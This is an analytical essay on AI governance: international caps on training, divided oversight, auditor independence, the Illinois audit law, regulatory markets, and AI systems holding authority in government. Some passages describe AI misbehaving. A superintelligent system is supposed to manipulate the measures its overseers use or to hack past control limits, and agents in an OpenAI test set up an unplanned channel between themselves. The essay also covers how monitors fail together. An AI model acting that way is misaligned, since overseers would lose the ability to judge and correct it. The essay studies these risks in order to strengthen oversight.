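The American government objects to a world authority more than to a deal with China. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, reports that at the United Nations in September, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, the day after Finland and Norway led the declaration by 22 countries. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but on the same trip he announced joint guardrails with Xi. He might therefore prefer a council of two powers, as in MIRI's draft, to a body in which every country has a say.

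Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that Guterres wants the wider kind, a framework that includes all countries. He made his request at the close of the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, where he also called for independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press governments to meet the deadline.

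Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's written result, the Bridgetown Call to Action, instead urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of chips and urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

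Mottley's demand conflicts with a cap on training if "build" includes frontier models. The shared pools do not conflict with a cap, because a regional data centre could also be a monitored facility. Many states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it offered them civilian nuclear technology in return for inspections, and MIRI's draft would similarly offer access to AI infrastructure. A country with no frontier laboratory and few chips would give up little by accepting this offer. The United States and China would give up far more, and neither has agreed to any limit on training.

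## Dividing the power among many bodies

A cap on training would need the American and Chinese governments to agree. Dividing power takes less agreement, because a state legislature can order an audit, or a company can let in an outside inspector, without waiting for either government. Polycentric governance means rule by several independent decision-making bodies with overlapping tasks, and the arguments for it are much older than AI.

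### Madison on checks and motives

James Madison defended the proposed American constitution in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788). He assumed that officials will take more power if they can, and he didn't expect written limits to stop them. He therefore argued that each branch of government needed the legal means to resist the others and that its members needed a personal reason to use them: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A senator who wants the Senate to matter will fight a president who bypasses it, even if she cares little about liberty.

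Madison also wanted the members of each branch to be independent of the other branches, with as little say as possible in appointing their members and as little reliance as possible on them for pay. He accepted an exception for judges, whom presidents and senators choose, partly because judges keep their posts for life and so soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them.

When power is divided among several bodies, their motive to check one another is the safeguard most likely to fail. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that American politicians are often more loyal to their party than to their branch. Congress then checks a president of the other party but indulges one of its own. Similarly, an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a motive to favour the company she is auditing.

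### Ostrom's fishers and police forces

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that shared fishing grounds or pastures without ruining them, and without the government control or private ownership that many economists had thought necessary. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers had quarrelled over the best places to set their nets. They agreed to list the places, draw lots each September and move to the next place each day, so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. They hardly needed inspectors, because anyone who took another fisher's place would be found when that fisher arrived.

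Ostrom compared successes like this with failures. The lasting arrangements tended to have clear boundaries, rules that users could help change, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small. Larger systems had several layers of organisation. In the 1970s, she and her colleagues had also studied American police forces, which reformers wanted to merge. Small and medium-sized forces generally patrolled at least as well as large ones, but crime laboratories worked better when they served a large area. Testing a frontier model is more like running a crime laboratory, since few people can do it, while handling patients' complaints about a hospital's diagnostic software is more like patrol.

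The fishers had advantages that AI regulators lack. They could see one another's boats, and they could survive a bad season and learn from it. One laboratory can't see another's training runs, most people at risk belong to no laboratory, and the harm from a single violation might be irreversible. Ostrom's work is good evidence for letting several agencies handle the ordinary harms of AI, but much weaker evidence that the companies could govern superintelligence among themselves.

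### The narrow corridor between despotism and disorder

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty needs a state strong enough to enforce the law and a society strong enough to control the state. A state that outgrows society becomes despotic, and where the state is too weak, people live under feuds, rigid customs or local bosses. The corridor lies between these two outcomes, and within it the state and society push each other to grow stronger.

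Britain around 1830 is one of the examples in *The Narrow Corridor*. London got a professional police force in 1829, and in 1832 Parliament gave more men the vote. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses AI to score the power of a country's state and civil society decade by decade. For Britain from 1829 to 1838, Claude Opus 4.8 counted newspapers, political unions and the growth of manufacturing towns as strengthening society. Because the prompt names the book, the model may be repeating the book's account, so the result illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

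Germany is a harder case, because it had many clubs and associations before 1933. Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found in *Bowling for Fascism* (2017) that people joined the Nazi Party faster in towns with more associations. A strong society therefore does not guarantee liberty. But the link disappeared in German states with more stable governments, which fits the claim that society and state must both be strong.

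In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier apply this theory to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They fear it could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government could use it to watch everyone and enforce every rule, leaving no room for officials' discretion. Or private groups could become so capable that the state loses its authority over them, for example because they swamp its courts with lawsuits or offer better services than it does. They look for these dangers in individual officials' decisions, the structure of agencies and the ways voters influence government. They recommend technical safeguards, institutions in which people keep meaningful oversight, and rules that agencies can adapt quickly.

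Their argument shows why a policy can protect against one danger while increasing the other. Forbidding a capability to everyone except the state strengthens the state, while publishing a model strengthens everyone else, including criminals. The theory is less helpful on quantities, because nobody can measure how wide the corridor is or how much AI a tax office can adopt before the balance shifts.

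### The arithmetic of checks and holders

Suppose three bodies check a laboratory, each misses 10% of violations, and an alarm from any one of them stops the work. If they miss violations independently, all three miss only 0.1% of violations (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they always miss the same ones, together they still miss 10%, and the second and third bodies add expense without catching any more violations.

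Most real checks are somewhere in between. Imagine that all three bodies read the same activity log, and that 5% of violations leave no trace in it. Each body still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the violations that the log does show. Together they miss

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.01%.

Nearly all the failures now come from the log, so a fourth body reading the same log would hardly help. A fourth body that also missed 10% but got its evidence elsewhere, perhaps from whistleblowers, would reduce the total failure rate to about 0.5%. The monitoring weakness that METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI shows that the problem is realistic.

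The decision rule matters as much as the number of bodies. If all three must agree before anyone can stop the work, they will stop a violation only when all three notice it, which happens 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. They would miss the other 27%, compared with 10% for one body acting alone. But if any one body can stop the work, more safe projects will be blocked. If each body wrongly objects to 5% of safe projects, at least one of them will object to about 14%.

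Each independent checker gives society another chance to prevent a catastrophe, but adding laboratories with the capability raises the risk. If one laboratory has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, twenty such laboratories have a combined chance of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Over ten years, the chance is about 10% for one laboratory and 87% for twenty. "Decentralising AI" can mean adding either checkers or laboratories, so people who call for it should say which they mean.

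A society can have both many laboratories and many checks on them. If three independent checks could catch and stop the causes of a catastrophe, twenty laboratories under them would have a total risk of about 0.02% a year. If the checks failed together, the risk would be about 2%. Twenty laboratories under good supervision could therefore be safer than one without any, though few people would expect supervision this good.

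This arithmetic omits the danger that a single holder could dominate everyone else. Suppose, for illustration, that one laboratory alone might seize power but that several would prevent each other from doing so. Twenty laboratories would then be safer than one only if the lone laboratory's yearly chance of seizing power were above about 17%. Three laboratories, whose combined accident risk is about 3%, would be safer than one if that chance were above about 2%. On these assumptions, having a few holders and many independent checkers is better than either extreme. But competition might raise each laboratory's accident risk above 1%, and three laboratories might conspire.

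### Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the checker

A good way to compare the arrangements Americans had adopted or proposed by early December 2026 is to look at appointment and pay, which concerned Madison, and at dismissal.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who can end the checker's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | The company | The company |
| Embedded evaluators | The company, by invitation | No common rule | The company, by withdrawing access |
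| June executive order | The President and his appointees | Taxpayers | The President |
| Illinois audit law, from 2028 | The company | The company, whatever the result | The company, though it needs an audit every year |
| California's SB 813 (2025 proposal) | The company, from bodies the state has approved | The company | The company, or the state by withdrawing approval |
| California's AB 1405 (2025 proposal) | The company, from a state register | The company | The company |

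#### The accord and embedded evaluators

The accord that President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September is one page long, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of protection: controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the others. The signatories also say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

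Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies are to meet and agree on standards themselves. Shared standards make audits easier to compare but also make it more likely that every auditor will miss the same problem. The layers of oversight also depend on one another, since a board committee that learns about a model from the internal team and the auditor will miss whatever both of them missed.

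Nobody can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that it doesn't appear to cover the rest of the industry. But it now has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team by 31 December. They "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, and they have committed to minimum standards for internal controls by the same date. It will be easier to check whether these bodies exist by the deadlines than to establish whether they work.

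The government has given itself a deadline too. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that Trump's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February, to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. It has commissioned a report on three areas of risk, including model control and accountability. The companies will therefore have chosen their auditors before the task force's deadline.

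The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September would inspect a laboratory more closely. Anthropic promised to admit them, and OpenAI said it would do the same. An embedded evaluator can see a problem during training, long before an annual auditor arrives, and can ask engineers what a strange result means. But a company that doesn't like the evaluator's findings can end the arrangement unless a contract or a law prevents it. Payment is less of a concern if a non-profit employs the evaluator. METR, for example, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits.

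American nuclear power stations show how a law could stop embedded evaluators from depending on the AI companies they evaluate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating station. It chooses them and moves them after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the staff. The industry covers most of the cost through compulsory fees, but no station can withhold an inspector's salary. An AI company could likewise pay for evaluators through compulsory fees without choosing them.

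#### State laws

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act is the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. It applies to frontier-model developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

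The company hires the auditor, but legislators tried to limit the auditor's dependence on the company. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the company apart from the fee, which can't depend on the result. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that auditors must have technical expertise in AI safety. The company must show them everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the company must also publish a high-level summary of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

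These are good rules, but an auditor who wants the job again next year still has a reason to be lenient. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this problem in an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India (2013). Under the existing system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, when 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

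Illinois bans audit fees that depend on the result, but lets the company choose its auditor. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much it matters by itself who chooses the auditor. Pollution is also easier to measure a second time than the safety of a model. Even so, Illinois could assign auditors and keep everything else in the law.

The Illinois audit tests whether a company has complied with the law and with the safety framework that the law requires it to write, so a company with a weak framework might pass. The penalties are also small. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a software supplier, the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can seek these fines. For the smallest company that the audit rule covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The duty to report serious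 incidents within 72 hours of learning of them may do more good sooner, since it starts on 1 January 2027.

The law also lets employees provide evidence, which matters if auditors and managers rely on the same records. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an anonymous channel through which employees can report concerns. The company must tell employees every month what it is doing about their concerns, and summarise the reports for its directors every quarter. An engineer who knows that a log is incomplete could report it without waiting for an auditor to ask.

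Two Californian proposals dealt with the auditors themselves. AB 1405, from the Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would in its 2025 form have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and accept complaints of misconduct. A register makes a dishonest auditor easier to find, but companies still choose their own auditors. An early version of state senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 went further. The attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI systems and could withdraw approval, for instance if a body lost its independence from the industry. Companies that volunteered for certification would get a defence against some lawsuits over injuries, which gives them a reason to take part. But if the certifier is careless, the injured person bears the loss. Davis Wright Tremaine noted in July 2026 that California still required no independent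 audits.

Madison thought that dividing power between the states and the federal government would give citizens a second layer of protection. The White House sees that division more as an obstacle. Its *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) cites a December 2025 order meant to protect companies from inconsistent and costly state laws. Fifty different audits would waste a lot of money. But if a federal law replaced Illinois's audit with a voluntary accord, companies would lose the only auditor that any of these arrangements requires them to hire.

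#### The June executive order

The government itself checks models under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order that Trump signed on 2 June. Officials must develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

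The companies neither appoint nor pay this checker, and it has secret intelligence that no auditor could match. But outsiders can't easily check its work. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finished the framework in August but didn't publish it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that it was still unpublished on 13 October. There are good reasons to keep a test of hacking ability secret, but those reasons don't apply to the procedure for choosing partners or to a company's means of appeal. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that smaller laboratories objected to the secrecy.

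There is also doubt about how voluntary the arrangement is. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's models. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. The administration approved a broad launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The think tank is a persistent critic of Trump, and a request is legally different from an order. But a company that has just seen the government act against a rival may feel pressure to comply with a request.

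The think tank worries mainly about abuse. The administration could secretly give one political party's national committee early access to a model and refuse it to the other's, or hold back a model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. There is no evidence that it has done either. The think tank would let a president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, but the president would have to disclose the restriction, courts would review it and Congress could override it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) likewise argues that if the government reviews frontier models, the public must be able to oversee the government. Acemoglu and Robinson would probably agree, since they argue that a stronger state is safe for liberty only if society's power over it also grows.

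### Regulatory markets

SB 813 resembled a proposal that Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield made in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, later co-founded Anthropic. They thought that governments lacked the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, but that companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves. Their alternative works as follows:

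1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident.
2. Private organisations develop ways to achieve it and apply for a licence to regulate.
3. Every AI company covered by the law must buy regulation from a licensed organisation and follow its rules.
4. The regulators compete for customers, for instance by achieving the outcome more cheaply.
5. The government checks their results and withdraws the licence of any that falls short.

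These regulators would write their own requirements and improve them as the technology changed, whereas an auditor in Illinois checks a company against existing requirements. They could also offer salaries closer to what laboratories pay.

Competing regulators might try to win clients by being lenient. Credit rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, because banks paid for ratings of the securities they wanted to sell and could take their business elsewhere. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The problem might be worse in AI, because there are so few customers. A regulator with five equally large clients would lose a fifth of its income if one of them left.

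Clark and Hadfield's reply relies on the fifth step. A lenient regulator may please its customers, but it loses them all if the government takes away its licence. A ministry can also supervise a few regulators by checking their results more easily than it can write detailed rules for a whole industry. The Gujarat experiment gives this some support, since private auditors became much more honest when their income stopped depending on the factories they audited and somebody checked their work.

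The reply works best for frequent harms. If a regulator's customers suffer twice as many data leaks as other regulators' customers, the government will find out within a year or two. Catastrophes may be too rare to expose a lax regulator in time. Suppose the government will accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year, and a lax regulator allows one in a hundred. That regulator still has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, so its record would probably look perfect when its licence came up for renewal.

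The government would therefore have to test the regulators another way. With a laboratory's help, it could secretly plant violations and count how many a regulator found. Out of fifty, a regulator that misses 10% would overlook about five and one that misses 40% about twenty, a large enough difference to act on. However, planted violations can only resemble dangers that somebody has already imagined, and designing them takes the expertise that the government hoped to get from the regulators. The government could also assign regulators to companies instead of letting companies choose. This would remove most of the reward for leniency and still let regulators compete for licences, but a company could not leave a regulator that was slow or incompetent.

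## Letting AI systems take part in governing

A government that lacks the expertise to supervise AI companies could turn to AI systems for it. How much power that would give away depends on each system's role. Suppose a city housing office has one empty flat and 400 applicants. If software sorts the applications by date, it is a *tool*, because a clerk set the task and can check the result. If it recommends a family and an official decides, it is an *adviser*. If the family it selects gets the flat unless somebody appeals successfully, it *holds binding authority*. The same program could fill any of these roles, because the office's rules and habits determine which one it has.

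### The Wisconsin sentencing case

In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that compares offenders with similar people and rates their risk of committing another crime from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe a sentence is. The judge still cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation, and he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

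Loomis appealed, partly because the program's maker, Northpointe, kept its method secret and he could not challenge it. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but tried to keep COMPAS scores advisory. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider them when deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision, but the scores cannot settle that question, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Each report must also carry written cautions, including that the method is secret, that nobody had yet validated the program for Wisconsin's population, and that the scores describe groups, not individuals. For example, a young, unemployed man with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision can score high for violence even if he has never committed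 a violent offence.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. In practice the difference is hard to observe. The sentencing judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and the justices accepted this. He may have been right, but nobody can check, because he had already seen the scores. Advice is useful only if it sometimes changes a decision, and it remains advice as long as the person who decides can weigh it against other evidence and sometimes rejects it.

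Wisconsin's judges were poorly placed to do that. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and got few answers. *State v. Loomis* (2017), an unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, doubts that the written cautions will help, because they encourage judges to be sceptical without telling them how far to discount a score. It adds that people rarely defy an algorithm's recommendation, and that a number they have seen tends to pull their judgement towards it even if they know it is weak evidence, an effect called anchoring. Journalists at ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants, though Northpointe disputed this.

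Courts could measure whether COMPAS is still only advising judges. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its own staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases. If judges almost never disagreed, they might be deferring to the scores, although they might also have reached the same view by themselves. A better test would be to withhold the scores in a random sample of cases and check whether the sentences differ.

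Time pressure can also lead people to treat an AI system's advice as a decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, military commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations in wartime. Commanders may have less time to check those recommendations than a judge, who can adjourn and reread the file.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system that had started as an assistant on the government's website, as minister for public procurement, a title that implied more authority than the law gave it. WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025) describes outraged members of parliament shouting as an avatar in folk costume delivered a speech saying that Diella had no ambitions or personal interests. The main attraction of such a system in a country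 with a long record of corrupt contracts is that software can't benefit from a bribe, but the people who maintain it and the officials who write a contract's requirements still can. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* calls the appointment a leap from helper to decision-maker, but notes that procurement will not be exclusively delegated to Diella.

Opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to annul the presidential decrees behind Diella's appointment. *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (Albanian Daily News, 2026) reports that the court refused on 8 October, mainly because the 39 lawmakers had no standing to bring the case and the disputed provisions had no constitutional effect of their own. The court also stressed that using AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers, responsibilities or accountability.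 If so, Diella is a minister in name only, and a human official still has to answer for each contract.

### Rulers and ruled with comparable minds

Officials in Wisconsin and Albania could probably understand their software if they had full access to it and made the effort. Rost asks what would happen to government if officials could not understand the software it used. He argues that theories of government rest on an unstated assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. John Rawls wanted political power to rest on reasons that all citizens can assess. Pettit's remedy for domination, or subjection to unchecked power, requires people to recognise when an official has overstepped. Legislatures that delegate power to an agency expect to be able to monitor the agency and take the power back. Few citizens read a 200-page court judgment, but a diligent citizen could follow it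 because she and the judge think in similar ways.

Rost assembles six tests for institutions that hold delegated power. He tries each test on an existing institution, then applies all six to an imaginary superintelligent authority.

| Test | What it asks | Existing case | Result for a superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | COMPAS in Wisconsin | Structural failure that needs new theory |
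| Accountability | Does it have to explain itself, and can anyone penalise it? | Central banks | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Non-domination | Can the people it governs contest what it does? | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
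| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels of government can't? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better design might fix |

The existing institutions pass only in part. Rome's senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis and resigned within sixteen days. Rost thinks such limits held because a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than his fellow citizens and could lose his reputation among them. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed EU law on strikes and other collective action. The Commission withdrew it, but said it did so because the law lacked support among governments, so the parliaments'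 formal power may have achieved little by itself. After the 2008 crisis, governments added new layers of financial supervision but gave the international board at the top no enforcement power.

Rost imagines a single AI system, far more capable than any person or institution, with binding authority in one field. People can suspend or dissolve it, and they must renew its mandate periodically. He assumes it is minimally aligned, meaning it at least tries to do the job it was given. His argument is conceptual, and he neither reports experiments nor predicts that such a system will exist. He doesn't consider a system that pursues its own aims, which would make matters worse, or several systems that check one another, which might make them better.

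### Why a central bank's checks can fail separately

A central bank answers for its decisions in three ways, and one can work when another has failed. It publishes minutes, its governor has to answer legislators' questions, and politicians choose the next governor. If the minutes are evasive, legislators can ask their own economists what to press the governor about. If the governor is evasive too, anyone can see that prices rose by 9% when the target was 2%, and the politicians can appoint somebody else.

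Suppose instead that the countries around an ocean let a superintelligent system set each country's yearly catch of fish. The system publishes its reasoning, but nobody can follow it. Legislators ask why the cod quota fell by a third and get an answer they can't evaluate. They still have the power to dismiss the system, but they can't tell when they should. All three checks depend on the overseers' ability to judge the system's work, so they all fail when that ability is lost. Rost adds that the tests of legitimacy and non-domination depend on much the same ability.

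This is a strong argument, but some checks work even if nobody understands the system. If its mandate expires after three years, the system loses its power on that date whether or not anyone has noticed a fault. However, the countries can let the mandate expire only if they can manage without the system, and after twenty years they may have no fisheries scientists left. To keep that option, they would have to go on paying for a human fisheries service, which would look like a waste of money for as long as the system worked well.

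### The four structural failures

Rost thinks better design might solve the problems of subsidiarity and resilience. Subsidiarity would fail because the system's authority would keep expanding. Legislatures might see how well it manages fish and lawfully vote to give it shipping too. In a crisis it might exceed its mandate, and people would probably approve afterwards if it succeeded. The limits of its authority would also be unclear, since ships disturb the places where fish spawn. Rost proposes a constitution that makes new transfers of power difficult, crisis rules agreed in advance, and an independent body to settle boundary disputes. Resilience would fail because everything depends on one system, so using several systems might help.

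Rost thinks the failures of legitimacy and non-domination need new theory. On legitimacy, he distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, was opaque because a company kept its method secret, which a law could change. Rost also cites research in which untrained volunteers with minimal information predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did, so it was not a superior mind either. A system is incomprehensible if people with full access to its reasoning still can't follow it. Rost expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible, because it would lose its advantage if it could reason only in ways that people understand.

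But people can often check an answer they could never have found. Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* reports that on 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpoge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. Independent mathematicians reportedly consider the proof almost certainly valid, and they can examine it without knowing how the model helped to find it. Some public decisions can be checked in a similar way. A railway timetable is hard to devise, but anyone can check that no two trains need the same platform at the same time. No such check will show that a fishing quota treats small ports fairly. Rost accepts that engineers might solve the real problem if it proved to be opacity.

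The usual remedy for domination is to reform the institution responsible. Rost argues that when domination comes from a gap in ability, there is no such institution to reform. But greater ability alone does not give a system power. The fisheries system has power because coastguards enforce its quotas, and it would have far more if it controlled the patrol boats. Limiting what a system can control may therefore prevent some of the domination that Rost thinks calls for new theory. However, the system might talk or hack its way past those limits, and nobody has shown that they would hold.

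Rost took his tests from democratic theory and applied them to something defined as beyond human understanding, so a critic might say that the tests guaranteed his conclusion. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that some institutions can pass, but not that a superintelligence ever could. His better reply is that sorting the failures shows designers which problems to work on. He treats each test as a necessary condition but admits that no existing institution passes all of them perfectly. The fisheries system should therefore also be compared with the ministers who set quotas now.

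### Raz and the case for delegation

The strongest case for delegation comes from that comparison. In 1992 Canada closed its northern cod fishery because the stock had collapsed, and about 30,000 people lost their work. The fishers had good reason to want a low total catch, but each boat gained by catching more, and ministers were reluctant to impose deep cuts.

Raz judges an authority by whether following its directions helps people do what they already have reason to do, and his account fits this case well. An authority that set the quota low enough would have served the fishers, even if they had not elected it. On this account, a superintelligent authority's right to decide would come from its service to people, which answers Estlund better than an appeal to its intelligence. Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, such as whom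 to marry. Some people would include self-government in that exception, though few would claim a right to destroy their own fishery.

Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI authority, but notes that it works only if people can judge the authority's record independently. A superintelligent system could predict how its overseers will measure its success, and could then influence those measurements. The cod collapse shows that a measure can mislead even when nobody manipulates it. In the 1980s scientists estimated the stock partly from how much fish boats caught for a given effort. Catches stayed good while the stock shrank, because the remaining fish gathered in dense shoals that modern boats could find.

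Overseers need independent evidence more than they need to match the system's intelligence. Suppose the system reports that the stock is growing by 3% a year when it is really shrinking by 2%. The ratio of the reported stock to the true stock then grows by about 5% a year (1.03/0.98), so a separate survey accurate only to within 20% would expose the error in the fourth year.

The system might distort the survey's results by protecting fish only where the survey ships go. Overseers could respond by choosing the survey sites at random after the quotas are fixed. They would also need to know how the stock would have fared under human management, so they could leave ministers in charge of a few randomly chosen fishing grounds and compare the results. Rost has a deeper worry, that only the system might be able to tell whether the chosen measures capture what people value. This seems too pessimistic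 for fishing, since a town would notice if its fishing industry collapsed. The worry is more convincing where harm is subtle, or where a decision is made only once, as in a pandemic, and overseers can't test another policy for comparison.

A track record could therefore justify giving an AI system authority over frequent decisions with measurable results, provided that someone else measures them. It would not justify authority over a whole society, where people disagree about what to measure.

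### Several systems that check one another

Rost suggests that several systems with different aims might check one another. If two systems recommend different quotas, ministers learn that at least one is wrong, even if they can't tell which. They can then choose the lower quota, because they can raise it next year but can't put fish back. Ministers learn less when the systems agree, because systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, and they may also cooperate. During OpenAI's hacking test, agents set up a message board that their developers had not planned. This is a reason not to assume that separate systems will stay independent, though it did not test Rost's suggestion, because nobody had asked the agents to check one another.

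Madison would have wanted each system to have a motive to oppose the others. Developers could try to create that motive by rewarding each system during training for finding another's errors. If this worked, it would improve resilience and perhaps reduce domination. It would do less for legitimacy, because citizens would be governed by the outcome of an argument they couldn't follow.

### AI as a fourth actor

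Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose checks and balances on a larger scale. They argue that some advanced AI systems have become a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. Their argument is based on what the systems do, such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets a loan, and does not imply that the systems are conscious or have legal personhood. They track five kinds of power among the four actors: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical. They write for liberal democracies with market economies.

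They mainly object that lawmakers treat AI as if it were a familiar product, platform or piece of infrastructure. Privacy law, for example, gives one person a remedy for one violation, but it does little if AI systems gradually change what a whole population reads and believes. The criticism is fair, but calling AI an actor may not solve the problem. Voters can dismiss a government, and a court can seize a company's assets, but an AI system has no office to lose and usually no property. It is also unclear what counts as one actor when rival companies run thousands of copies of the same model. The label might even help a company blame its product for the company's own choices.

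Letting people, states, companies and AI systems all check one another would create another problem. Madison's branches could resist one another, but an AI system that could resist the state would fail Rost's test of corrigibility. It would be safer for people, states and companies to check AI systems without giving those systems any power they could defend. The Albanian court's position is compatible with this because it leaves public powers and responsibilities where they were.

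### Wang's objection to a "handover"

A society could also give up control without appointing an AI system to any position. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, published an essay, *Superintelligence is Arriving*. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes its central sentence: "We should not be okay with a ‘handover’ of society to AI." Wang finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He expects that AI could speed up nearly every field beyond what people can understand or monitor. Rost's condition of comparable minds would then fail in laboratories and offices before any parliament voted to delegate power to AI.

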